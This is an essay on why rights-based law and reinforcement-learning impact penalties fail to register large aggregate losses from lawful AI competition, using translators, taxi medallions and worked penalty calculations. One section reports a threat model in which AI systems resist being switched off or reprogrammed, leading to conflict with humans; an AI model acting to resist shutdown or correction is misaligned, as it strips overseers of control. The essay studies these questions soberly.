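# When lawful competition by AI systems adds up to a large loss: why rights and per-action penalties miss it, and what could register it

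## The problem and the two tools that miss it

An AI translation service that wins a job from a human translator by charging less has usually broken no law. The translator loses one fee and looks for the next client. If the service wins thousands of jobs, the going rate for translation falls, the next client uses the service too, and a skill that took years to learn earns little. Nobody has taken or damaged anything that the translators own. A *devaluation* is a fall in what a person's labour, asset or business can earn, caused by competition alone. Lawyers have long called a real loss that someone causes without breaching a duty *damnum absque injuria*, or harm without wrong.

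A rule for these losses would have to register their total and still leave ordinary trade alone. A ban on underselling would stop the machine from taking the thousandth job, but it would also stop it from taking the first, and it would stop a new bakery from charging less than the old one across the street. A court that looks for wrongdoing job by job will find none, so it will miss the total.

Two existing tools can miss this kind of loss because they normally apply to one act or one agent at a time, and the loss is large only when added up across many. The first is the law of rights, which some researchers now want to design AI systems to follow. The second is the *impact penalty*, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers subtract the penalty from that reward based on how far the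 agent's behaviour moves the world from some reference state.

### One phone call at a time

In a recent case, ATLF (2025), the French association of literary translators, reported on 15 December that several dozen regular translators for the romance publisher Harlequin had received phone calls, one after another, telling them that their current contracts would be their last. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the output. The translators could seek that work, at cut rates and with no guarantee of getting it. Because they are self-employed authors, the publisher owed them no dismissal procedure or notice, even after twenty years, and they have no right to unemployment benefit. ATLF compared the result to an invisible *plan social*, an employer's mass-layoff plan. It was invisible because the publisher's work with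 each translator ended through a separate call about a separate contract.

HarperCollins France, which publishes Harlequin there, gave Publishers Weekly (2026) a milder account. It said it was "conducting tests" with an agency whose experienced translators use AI for part of their work, and that it had released no collection translated solely by machine. Sales had been falling, and it wanted to keep the price of its Azur series at €4.99. The two sides disagree about how far the change has gone, but neither describes anything unlawful, and readers who still pay €4.99 benefit if the translation is decent.

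The same thing is happening beyond these few dozen translators. Publishers Weekly, covering a report on Europe's translation markets, also points to Kindle Translate, which Amazon launched in November 2025 for self-published authors. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid. The article also cites a survey by the Swedish union DIK in which 36% of translators said AI had made work harder to get and 46% reported pressure on pay. A union survey is weak evidence about what caused these problems, but if the respondents are even roughly right, no single customer of Google or Amazon caused them.

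The total loss also can't be worked out from a single hire. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, and each firm takes the cheapest adequate applicant for each opening. Where demand for the firms' products barely responds to price, the model yields 7.2 percentage points of extra unemployment. Where demand responds strongly, the figure is near zero, because cheap AI labour lets firms expand and keep people employed. These are model results, not measurements, but they illustrate a problem for any rule, because an individual hire looks the same in both markets.

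### Why the translator has no claim

The standard vocabulary for who owes what to whom comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations and then drew false conclusions from the shared name. He limited *right* to a claim against another person, who always has a matching *duty*. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y owes X a duty to stay off. A *privilege* is the absence of a duty. X may walk on the land because X owes nobody a duty to keep off it. Y then has a *no-right*, a term Hohfeld coined to mean that Y has no claim that X stay away.

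| One party has | The other party has | In the translation market |
|---|---|---|
| a right (claim) | a duty | The translator has delivered a book and can claim her fee; the publisher must pay it. |
| a privilege | a no-right | The operator of the AI service may bid for the next book; the translator has no claim that it hold back. |

Hohfeld's most useful example is a shrimp salad. Its owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not promise to leave the dish alone. If X eats the salad, he violates nobody's right. If one of the owners grips the dish so firmly that X gets nothing, that violates no right of X's either. Two sellers who want the same commission stand in much the same position. The translator has the privilege of seeking the work and so does the company that operates the AI service, and one of them will go home without it. (The privilege belongs to the company and not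 to the software because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, current law traces harm to a principal who bears obligations.)

The translator's liberty to earn her living does not imply that everyone else has a duty not to prevent it. Hohfeld discussed an opinion in which the judge Lord Lindley inferred such a general duty from the liberty. The duty needs a separate argument, and Hohfeld thought that whether to add a claim of this kind was "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

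Privileges also hold between particular people. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), a restatement in formal logic, treats a privilege as a permission toward one other party, who has no claim to the contrary. So if Harlequin had promised a translator the next ten Azur novels, she would have a claim against Harlequin, but the promise by itself would not give her one against the firm that makes the translation software.

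This scheme does not add up losses across cases. The thousandth bid rests on the same privilege as the first, and a rival with no right against any single bid has no right against all of them together. Courts have reached this result for rival traders, and proposals to make AI systems respect people's boundaries also have to face it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the usual justification for the privilege in *Chapter 5 Applications* of *On Liberty*. He wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from the loss of others, but that people are better off overall if such losses deter no one. Disappointed competitors therefore have no legal or moral right to be protected from these losses. Because Mill's argument depends on the total effect of competition, it supports the privilege where competition leaves people better off overall, and gives it much less support where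 competition does not.

Building the law into AI systems leaves the gap in place. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes *legal alignment* as designing AI agents that refrain from unlawful conduct and fulfil their legal obligations. A legally aligned translation service would refuse to steal a rival's client list but would still underbid her. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that a system might follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. That is a problem in other settings, but here letter and purpose agree, because the law of competition is meant to let the cheaper seller win.

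AI-specific regulation does not obviously close the gap. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) compares thirty-two governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, and finds none with a quantitative, enforceable limit on aggregate effects such as job displacement. A firm can comply with every requirement of the Act and still eliminate thousands of jobs. The Act classes AI-assisted hiring as high-risk, but it regulates the fairness of individual hiring systems, not the level of employment. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes a single computable score for social welfare as the remedy, which takes far more trust to accept than the diagnosis. The diagnosis is plausible on its own, because the harm arises from many deployments that each comply with the rules but share one labour market.

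### What an impact penalty subtracts

Impact penalties began with a different worry. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly has said nothing about the vase in its path, and it would take forever to list everything the robot should leave intact. The penalty stands in for the list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. Slightly simplified, it is

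$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task, such as profit for a translation service. The designer compares the actual state with a baseline state $b_t$, and the deviation measure $d$ turns the difference into a number. The scale $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much task reward the agent must give up for each unit of deviation.

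The penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which writes the penalty's scale as $\beta$, explains this with a vase and an omelette. At the right scale, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the agent will still break eggs because it cannot earn the large reward for an omelette any other way. Finding the right scale is harder when an agent's everyday actions disturb its surroundings a great deal, as when a cheap seller routinely undersells its rivals. Lindner and colleagues, who write the scale as $\lambda$, point out that a large value then leaves the agent doing nothing, while a small one may allow harmful side effects.

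Three baselines recur in this literature:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action.

In this literature, a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). Comparing today's translation market with that of 2020 doesn't imply that the 2020 market was fair. The choice of baseline still matters a great deal, as an example with one AI seller will show.

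Someone must also choose which changes the deviation measure counts, because any act rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Naiff and Goel (2023) stress this in *Low-impact agency*, their review of the field. One proposal they discuss is a list of billions of features of the world, detailed enough to include the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Such a list could also include the going rate for a translated page, so the formula itself doesn't rule out counting a devaluation.

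Other measures look at what remains possible. The *relative reachability* measure of Krakovna and colleagues is

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all possible states and $R(x; s)$ is now not a reward but a score for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. For every state, the measure asks how much harder it has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, ignores any gains, and takes the average. A related measure, *attainable utility*, replaces the single states with a set of goals and asks how well the agent could pursue each of them.

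The score measures what the agent itself can still bring about, not what the translator can, although her loss is of a similar kind. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*. An AI service that takes the translator's last client has not reduced its own options. It could perhaps even restore her clients by withdrawing from the market, in which case the measure counts that better state as still reachable and adds little or nothing to the penalty, even though the translator cannot make the service withdraw.

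### Income, options and rights

Arguments about AI and work often fail to distinguish between a loss of earned income, a loss of options and the violation of a right. A person's *options* are the range of goals they could still reach by their own actions. A person's right is violated only if someone breaches a duty owed to them.

Any of these can occur without the others. A translator with a good pension who loses her last client a month before retiring loses some income but hardly any options. A translator who moves to correcting machine output at her old pay, if such a job exists, keeps her income but may lose her way back into literary translation. A rival who reads her client files without permission violates a right even if she never loses a client. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a reason to watch options in particular. As AI agents replace human judgment, each handover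 can look reasonable while people gradually lose the ability to direct their own lives, and this loss barely appears in a company's accounts. That report places the problem outside its scope.

The Harlequin case shows how easily a loss can be mistaken for a rights violation. *French Translators Replaced by AI Tools at Harlequin Publishing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which translators' associations report "labor rights violations". In its statement, ATLF complains of nearly the opposite, that its members had no right to notice or unemployment benefit in the first place. The difference matters for policy because treating every loss as a violation would make every successful competitor a wrongdoer, while counting only violations would leave out what happened to the translators.

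### Three tests for a rule

The cases that follow come from courts, experiments, trade law and tax policy. The same questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the rule register the total? Its response should differ when a profession loses most of its work and when one translator loses one job. Adding up thousands of charges that are each close to zero is not enough if the combined loss is large.

2. Does it leave ordinary competition free? This is hard even in a small laboratory setting. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that did one another favours, some of which harmed a team absent from the exchange. A penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm, among favours set up as traps, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also lowered the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the safety came from less cooperation. A market rule that worked in the same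 way would protect translators partly by discouraging trade.

3. Can it say who should change what? A national unemployment figure registers a total perfectly well and gives no particular seller, buyer or government an instruction. Rights do much better on this point, because every breached duty belongs to someone. When a thousand sellers have each exercised a privilege, a rule has to find some other ground for asking one of them to charge more, sell less or pay into a fund, or for asking the public to bear the cost instead.

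## Taxi licences: what the law says when competition destroys value

Nobody can say exactly how much a cheaper rival has cost a translator, because her skill has no quoted price, but taxi medallions did have one. A medallion is a city licence, a metal plate on the hood, that lets a cab pick up passengers who hail it on the street. New York had nearly 13,600 of them in 2017, according to Business Insider's *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have lost*, and Yousef's *Changes in taxi industry leave cab owners underwater* puts Chicago's limit at roughly 7,000. An owner could drive under the licence, lease it to another driver, sell it or borrow against it. Then Uber and Lyft began sending out cars that needed no medallion. Owners kept their medallions, which still permitted everything they had before, but buyers would pay far less for them.

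### What the plate was worth

Medallion prices had climbed steeply before they fell. A New York medallion went from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, according to Rosenthal's investigation for the *New York Times*. By 2016 the price was around $600,000 (Brooklyn Eagle, 2025), and Business Insider reports one sale at $241,000 in March 2017. In Chicago, the median price was about $70,000 in 2007, $357,000 in 2013 and $270,000 in May 2015, according to *Taxi Drivers Have Uber Problem As Medallion Values Plummet* (Bochnowski, 2015). By 2017 the price was around $50,000, according to WTTW's *Chicago's Taxi Industry Is In Crisis*. One owner told NBC Chicago (2021) that his medallion was worth $12,000.

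Valued at these prices, New York's medallions lost about $11 billion on paper between 2014 and 2017, and Chicago's lost about $2 billion between 2012 and 2017. Ride-hailing caused only part of this loss. Rosenthal found that lenders had pushed New York prices far above what the medallions were worth by making risky loans to drivers who could not afford them, and that some industry leaders had deliberately overpaid to keep prices rising. Yellow-cab revenue fell by only 9% in 2016, so the 77% fall in the medallion's price over three years is hard to explain unless a bubble was also bursting.

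Chicago's figures on taxi trips and drivers' income are clearer evidence of competition. WTTW reports that trips dropped from 2.29 million in January 2014 to 1.1 million in January 2017, while the monthly income of a driver with an active medallion fell from $5,276 to $3,206.

For a while, the official statistics missed the fall in New York taxi licence prices. According to an article on the news site VI Consortium, the city's taxi commission reported that average prices were holding near their record because it left out sales more than $10,000 below the previous month's average, the kind a falling market produces.

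### Who bore the loss

Bochnowski, while writing about the damage to cab drivers, still judged that the new services were helping consumers "on a massive scale". The losses fell on whoever held a medallion when the price dropped, and hardest on people who had recently borrowed to buy one. Small family businesses owned 39% of Chicago's medallions, according to *Run Off the Road* (2017), a report from the city's cab drivers' union.

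John Aikins was one of these owners. He told In These Times (*Cab Drivers Union Says Chicago Taxi Industry Is Nearing Collapse*) that he had bought a medallion for $70,000 about fifteen years earlier, paid it off, and used it as collateral for a second. He had planned to retire that year on the proceeds. ABC7 Chicago's *Cab crash* reported that his cab was among 579 in foreclosure. He had lost some of his income and could no longer stop working.

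New York eventually paid for part of the damage. In November 2020, after nine drivers had died within twelve months, the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020) called on the city to back the drivers' loans. In the programme that followed, the city paid $30,000 per medallion if the lender cut the loan to $200,000, according to New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024). The programme had cost nearly $62 million by May 2024, and hundreds of drivers remained in debt because their lenders would not agree. In a City of New York press release, a state senator put the debt forgiven at $356 million across 1,789 medallions.

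The officials who defended this relief blamed predatory lending. That made the relief easier to justify, because lending to someone who can't repay looks like a wrong and offering a cheaper ride does not. It also shaped who got help, since an owner who had paid off his medallion had no loan to reduce and bore the whole fall in its value himself.

### A licence is not a right to customers

In 2014, Chicago passed an ordinance that let ride-hailing companies set their own fares and operate under lighter rules than taxis. Taxi and livery companies, along with firms that lent to them and insured them, sued the city on seven grounds. Their main claim was that the city had taken their property for public use without paying for it, which the US Constitution forbids. Posner (2016), writing for a federal appeals court in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago*, rejected all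 seven claims.

Posner reasoned that the city had sold medallion owners the right to run a taxi. If it had confiscated their medallions, they would have had a claim, but it had only exposed them to new competitors. A licence to run a coffee shop, he wrote, does not let the licensee stop a tea shop from opening. Even a patent, which is an exclusive right, doesn't protect its holder from someone who invents a different product that does the same job. The medallion owners had never been able to keep out buses or bicycles, and they couldn't keep out additional taxis either, because the city had reserved the power to issue more medallions. Posner asked why Uber should be different, and noted that the owners had no answer.

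He also quoted a Boston ruling, worded nearly in Hohfeld's terms, that someone who runs a taxi without a medallion breaks the city's rules but doesn't violate the medallion owners' property rights. The duty to stay out of the taxi trade was owed to the city, so the city could decide how far it extended.

The owners also argued that if Uber was going to compete with them, it should have to follow the same rules. The trial judge had thought this argument worth hearing. Posner replied that many cities license dogs but not cats, and dog owners have no constitutional complaint about it. An Uber customer signs up in advance, agrees to terms and sees the driver's name and photograph, but a passenger who waves down a cab usually knows nothing about the driver. That gives the city a reason to screen taxi drivers and fix their fares. If every entrant had to follow all the rules that bind existing firms,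 any entrant with lower costs would lose its advantage.

Owners who brought similar claims in New York also lost. The reasoning seems right about what the owners had bought, but the size of the loss plays no part in it. Posner gave no figure for the loss, and on his view he didn't need one, because the legal answer is the same whether the price of a medallion falls 5% or 86%. He held that the choice belonged to the city, not that Chicago was wise to let Uber in or that it should refuse to help the owners.

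### Schoolmasters, bridges and tea ships

English judges had reached much the same answer six centuries earlier. In 1410 two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had been charging 40 pence or two shillings per child each quarter, and after he arrived they could get only 12 pence, a cut of at least half. *Legal History*, Boston University School of Law's database of medieval court reports, records that Judge William Hankford answered with the maxim *damnum absque injuria*, meaning loss without legal injury. He said that if my neighbour builds a mill and takes my customers, I have no claim, but I do if he stops the water from reaching my mill. His colleague Robert Hill thought it virtuous and charitable for another qualified man to come and teach. The masters lost and had to pay a penalty for bringing the case.

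The ruling is slightly less clear-cut than its fame suggests. Chief Justice William Thirning also reasoned that education was a spiritual matter, which his court could not try. William Skrene, arguing for the masters, reasonably countered that the holder of a market could sue a rival whose new market harmed the existing one. So the law of the time protected some sellers from competition, when they held something that the court recognised as theirs.

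About three hundred years later, Chief Justice Holt used another school as an example in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, a case about a man who had frightened ducks away from his neighbour's decoy pond. Holt said that anyone may open a second school and draw away the first school's pupils, but may not shoot guns at them to keep them from attending. Liability depends on the competitor's method, even though the first schoolmaster loses the pupil either way.

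An older loss led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837). In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it chartered a second company, whose bridge ended about 800 feet from the first on the Boston side and later became free. Travellers switched, and the official report describes the value of the first company's franchise as "entirely destroyed". The company argued that its charter implied a promise not to allow a competing bridge. Chief Justice Taney accepted that the decision could seriously affect many people financially. But the Court ruled that a public grant gives only the rights it states, and the charter did not promise exclusivity. Otherwise the old turnpike companies could have demanded payment from every railway and canal built along their routes.

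Massachusetts had compensated owners threatened by new competition before. When the first bridge replaced a ferry owned by Harvard College, the bridge company's charter required it to pay Harvard £200 a year. In 1792, when the state allowed another bridge upriver that might reduce the company's tolls, it extended the company's charter from forty years to seventy. Under the 1837 ruling, the legislature could still grant such concessions, but the company could not demand them. A company could also protect itself in advance by securing exclusive rights in its charter. A note in the official report cites a later case in which a charter that barred other bridges within two miles bound the state as a contract.

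In all these cases the loss came from one rival or one decision. *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* raised the harder question of what happens when many act together. A group of shipowners in the China tea trade wanted to keep the Mogul company out. They gave rebates to customers who shipped only with them, sent extra ships to ports where Mogul was loading, and cut their rates below Mogul's. In the Court of Appeal in 1889, Lord Justice Bowen listed what would have made this unlawful: fraud, intimidation, obstruction, or deliberately getting someone to break a contract. The shipowners had done none of these. The House of Lords agreed in December 1891, in a decision reported in 1892.

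Lord Bramwell, one of the judges in the House of Lords, saw two answers to the objection that an act which is lawful for one person can't become unlawful because several people do it. The first was that a person may be able to cope with one opponent but not with several at once. The second was that an act may be a wrong too small to justify legal action when one person does it, but large enough when many do. He still found for the shipowners, because they had violated no right of Mogul's.

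Bramwell's second answer can't help the translators, because it applies only when a small wrong is multiplied, and underbidding isn't a wrong. His first answer might help, because people can be outmatched without anyone doing wrong. But the firms in the association had agreed on a plan, while thousands of AI sellers who each cut their price for their own reasons have made no agreement.

Legislatures later overrode part of this tolerance. *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade* (1996) says that most common-law countries passed statutes against cartels after *Mogul* had barred the cartels' victims from claiming damages. Plain price-fixing became a crime in Britain only under the Enterprise Act of 2002, according to the summary of a House of Lords ruling in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2008). These statutes show that lawmakers can impose liability for joint conduct that judges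 had tolerated, but the liability depends on an agreement.

### Setbacks and wrongs

Bowen's list of forbidden methods closely matches the exceptions Mill made in his defence of competition: fraud, treachery and force. Mill wrote that trade is a social act, and he based his defence on the cheaper and better goods that free trade gives people, not on the winner's personal freedom.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the distinction its standard modern form in *Harm to Others* (1984). "Harm" can mean any setback to someone's interests, or it can mean treating someone unjustly. Feinberg argued that the criminal law should concern itself only with setbacks that are also wrongs. By that test, the medallion owners, like the Gloucester masters, suffered a setback but were not wronged.

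Feinberg also discussed pollution, which is closer to the problem of many small acts. Exhaust from a million cars hurts people even though no single car's exhaust does. He thought lawmakers have to decide how much pollution the air can take, and how to share that amount out, before anyone can say that a particular driver has exceeded their share and done wrong. On this view, a rule can make an act wrong that wasn't wrong before.

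### What changes when the rival can be copied

Two practical arguments support the rule that nobody has a right against competition. Buyers gain from competition, and a right against devaluation would let every established seller veto every newcomer. The veto argument is very strong against a right to keep rivals out, but weaker against a right to compensation, since Boston's bridge was built even though Harvard received £200 a year. But if a new café had to compensate the old one for each lost customer, it would probably never open, so a general right to compensation would bring back much of the veto.

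A third argument, which the judges mostly left unspoken, is that gains and losses may roughly even out over a lifetime. The company that lost its tolls in 1828 had earlier taken them from a ferry. A seller who loses to a newcomer one year still benefits from competition as a buyer every year, and may be the newcomer next time.

In all these cases, something limited how much business the newcomer could take. The rival schoolmaster could teach only one roomful of children. Uber needed drivers. ABC7 Chicago counted about 227,000 registered ride-hailing drivers in the city, more than thirty for each medallion, but these were people earning fares, and a cab driver could become one of them. An AI translation service can take on more work without adding a translator, because its operator just starts another copy and pays for the computing power.

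The buyers' gain survives this change and may well grow, because the price can fall towards the cost of running the software. But most buyers also live by selling their work, and cheap translations don't make up for a lost income. (Economists treat lower pay after a rival enters as a transfer from sellers to buyers, which is inefficient only under particular conditions.)

AI competition weakens the argument from evening out the most. When fees in Gloucester fell to 12 pence, a fourth master had little reason to move there, which limited how far fees could fall. Copies of a program keep entering a market even at prices no person could live on. A displaced schoolmaster could try another town, but a translator can't move anywhere the software hasn't reached. If the same system also takes up copywriting and bookkeeping, her fallback jobs pay less too. She is also unlikely to be the next newcomer,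 since the software wins business by not needing her kind of labour.

The argument against giving established sellers a veto is stronger when the newcomer is an AI system that can be copied. A system able to enter a hundred trades would face a hundred sets of established sellers, each with the power to stop it. Blocking a single copy would also achieve nothing, because another would take the job. Copying therefore weakens the case for leaving the losers with nothing, but it gives them no better claim to keep the newcomer out.

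### Safety as respect for boundaries

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a standard that would have the same gap. They want advanced AI to respect people's boundaries, by analogy with a cell, which stays alive while its membrane holds. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suggests that humanity could agree on a minimal boundary for each person and have AI systems leave it intact. The standard is attractive because an AI could follow it by knowing where people's boundaries are, without knowing what people want.

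The mathematical version starts from a map of causes and effects in which a person's inside and outside affect each other only through a boundary layer, such as the senses and the skin. The researcher davidad, who wants to use the idea in a large safety programme, proposes that an AI has pierced that layer if its action makes the simple model of the person, with its normal channels, worse at predicting what happens. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce the layer, because hearing is a normal channel. Walling someone into their house with concrete probably does, because the model predicts that people can walk out.

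One commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries*, a companion post, objected that if someone removes all the food from your local supermarkets, you starve, yet nobody has touched your boundary. The post's author accepted the general point but suggested that the farmer's boundary might be involved. Asked a similar question, davidad said that destroying a person's food sources is "almost surely not" a boundary violation, so an AI would also need some positive goals, such as providing clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He confirmed in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety.

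That reply deals with starvation but not with devaluation, since a translator with food, water and clean air can still lose her career. Davidad was also asked a question closer to her case, whether giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway violates their boundary. He said probably not, as long as they can refuse it. That is clearly right for the customer, but if an AI gives free food to the whole town, the grocer goes out of business. Nobody has crossed his boundary either, because the loss reaches him through normal channels, when customers stop coming.

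Extending the boundary to cover property would not help the grocer much. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that a shopper's food sources belong to a farmer. The grocer owns his shelves and stock but not his customers' future visits. Posner made the same point to the medallion owners. To protect the grocer's trade, the boundary would have to include a share of the market, and a second grocer would then violate it by opening a shop.

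Davidad's most ambitious aim, to formalise a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, might reach further. One way to do this would be to have an AI treat people as players in a shared game rather than as part of the background. People whose work nobody will buy have arguably been excluded in something like this sense. But he said he had not thought much about this direction, and it isn't yet clear from the idea how large a role each player should get.

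### If the rival has rights of its own

So far the right to compete has belonged to the companies that run the software. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some AI systems should hold such rights themselves. They worry about violent conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under current law a company may switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has reason to resist, and humans have reason to strike first. In their model each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

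Their remedy is to let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for basic legal wrongs, as corporations already can. A system might cure a disease in return for computing power. Each deal leaves both parties better off, and over time the prospect of further trade becomes worth more to them than a fight. The proposal is meant to prevent catastrophe, and it may be a good way to do that. But the gain from a contract goes to its two parties, and the translator who would otherwise have had the job isn't one of them.

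If anything, her legal position would get slightly worse. An AI system with these rights could sue her if she sabotaged its work, but she would still have no claim if it underbid her. Although only she has to earn a living, the limits Holt and Bowen set on rivals would protect both sellers equally.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Part of their case rests on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its time may be so valuable elsewhere that it makes sense to leave some work to people. Suppose an hour of AI time yields either $1,000 worth of medical research or two translated chapters. Using the AI to translate then costs $500 a chapter in lost research, so a human translator can charge up to that much. But if the operator can run another copy for $1 an hour, no research is lost, a chapter costs 50 cents, and the translator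 can charge no more than that. Comparative advantage still gives her something to sell, but whether she can live on it depends on how scarce the AI's time is.

The proposal could help her in one way. Salib and Goldstein argue that such rights would make it possible to place enforceable legal duties directly on AI systems, and a system that owns property can pay what it owes. A legislature could then charge AI sellers for part of displaced workers' losses, but it would first have to work out each seller's share.

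## One AI seller in a market of translators: what each baseline counts

An impact penalty is based on the size of the loss and, unlike a court judgment, doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. Whether it counts a loss that builds up job by job depends largely on the baseline used.

Suppose a single AI translation service enters a market of human translators. Let $V$ be the translators' attainable value, a score for how much they could still achieve by their own efforts, and set it at 100 when the service arrives. Each job the service takes lowers $V$ by 0.05 and earns the service 1. If the service takes all 1,000 jobs, $V$ falls by 50, to 50. The numbers are made up, and the example assumes that someone can measure $V$, which is itself a hard problem. The service maximises its fees minus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

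### Small charges that add up correctly

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty compares the market after a job with the market as it would be had the service skipped only that job. Assume for now that the market stays put whenever the service does nothing. The baseline for each job is then the market as the previous job left it, and each job costs 0.05. Over the whole run the penalties come to

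$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\big(V(b_t)-V(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\big(V(s_{t-1})-V(s_t)\big)=V(s_0)-V(s_{1000})=50$$

Every value of $V$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel in a telescoping sum. The service therefore pays for exactly the loss it causes, no matter how thin the slices are.

Splitting the work into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total penalty either. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced attainable utility preservation, argues this from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports this argument by proving that a closely related measure of difference is a true distance, so the rule applies to it.

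The problem arises when the service decides whether to take a job. With $\lambda$ at 1, each job earns a fee of 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the service takes it. The fee and penalty are the same for the thousandth job as for the first. By then the service has earned 1,000 in fees and incurred 50 in penalties, and the translators have lost half of what they had. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't change these decisions until it reaches 20, where every job breaks even at once.

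| $\lambda$ | Net gain from the first job | Net gain from the thousandth job | Jobs taken | Translators' value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 21 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 100 |

No setting makes the service take 400 jobs and leave the rest. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Naiff and Goel point out that the method assumes a gradual change with a safe and useful range in between, which this market lacks.

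*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This improves on tuning $\lambda$ by hand, but it would help the translators only if someone had defined "violation" so that a thousand jobs that each look harmless could together count as one violation.

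The penalty isn't broken at $\lambda = 1$, though, because if every job does the same harm, a designer who accepts the first has no obvious reason to refuse the thousandth. But later losses to a profession probably do more harm than earlier ones, since a translator who loses one of twenty clients can look for another, while one who loses nineteen leaves the trade.

Suppose instead that the harm per job grows, so that the $n$th job lowers $V$ by $0.0001 \times n$. The total after 1,000 jobs is again about 50. With $\lambda$ at 20, the service now stops after about 500 jobs, when the translators have lost about 12.5, and the penalty for its first job is almost zero. For a single seller, a better measure of the loss can therefore allow the early jobs and stop the later ones, which no baseline does. This works only if the designer knows in advance how quickly the harm per job rises and one seller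 causes all of the harm. The second condition fails as soon as many sellers share the market.

A cap on the total penalty can also limit the loss. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the agent an impact budget and carries past penalties forward, so the agent doesn't get a new budget each day. A hard cap of 10 on the running total would stop the translation service after it had taken 200 jobs. But the post's method also resets the total after each *epoch*, a long planning period, so five epochs with a cap of 10 each would still take the translators down to 50.

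### Where the sum leaks

The penalties add up to 50 only if the system records every small effect, but an agent penalized for every trivial consequence would never act. Naiff and Goel therefore describe an impact tolerance, a level below which an act counts as low-impact. With a tolerance of 0.1 per job, all 1,000 jobs pass, but if the 0.1 applies to the total loss, the service has to stop after two jobs.

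Whether rounding causes the same problem depends on what is rounded. If the designer rounds $V$ itself to whole numbers, about nineteen jobs in twenty incur no penalty and the twentieth incurs a penalty of 1, so the total penalty is still 50. If the designer rounds the effect of each job, the total is zero. Lindner and colleagues repeat a recommendation from earlier work on low-impact AI that agents should not represent the world in too much detail. For example, an agent that forecasts online sales should model broad aggregates and not each customer. This is sensible advice for avoiding paralysis, and it does not harm the translators as long as the system keeps a running record of the aggregates before taking differences between them.

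A second kind of leak appears when the market moves by itself. In general, the stepwise penalties over $T$ steps come to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(b_t)-V(s_t)\big)=\big(V(s_0)-V(s_T)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(s_{t-1})-V(b_t)\big)$$

The last sum adds up what the translators would lose at each step even if the service did nothing at that step. It is zero if the market stays the same whenever the service does nothing. In a real market, it includes the effects of other people's actions, for which the service shouldn't be penalized, but also the delayed effects of jobs the service took earlier.

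For example, suppose that after 600 jobs so few students apply to translation schools that the schools close a year later, which lowers $V$ by another 30 and brings the full loss to 80. When the schools close, skipping one more job would not save them, so the closure is already part of the baseline. The service therefore pays for 50, and nobody pays for the remaining 30.

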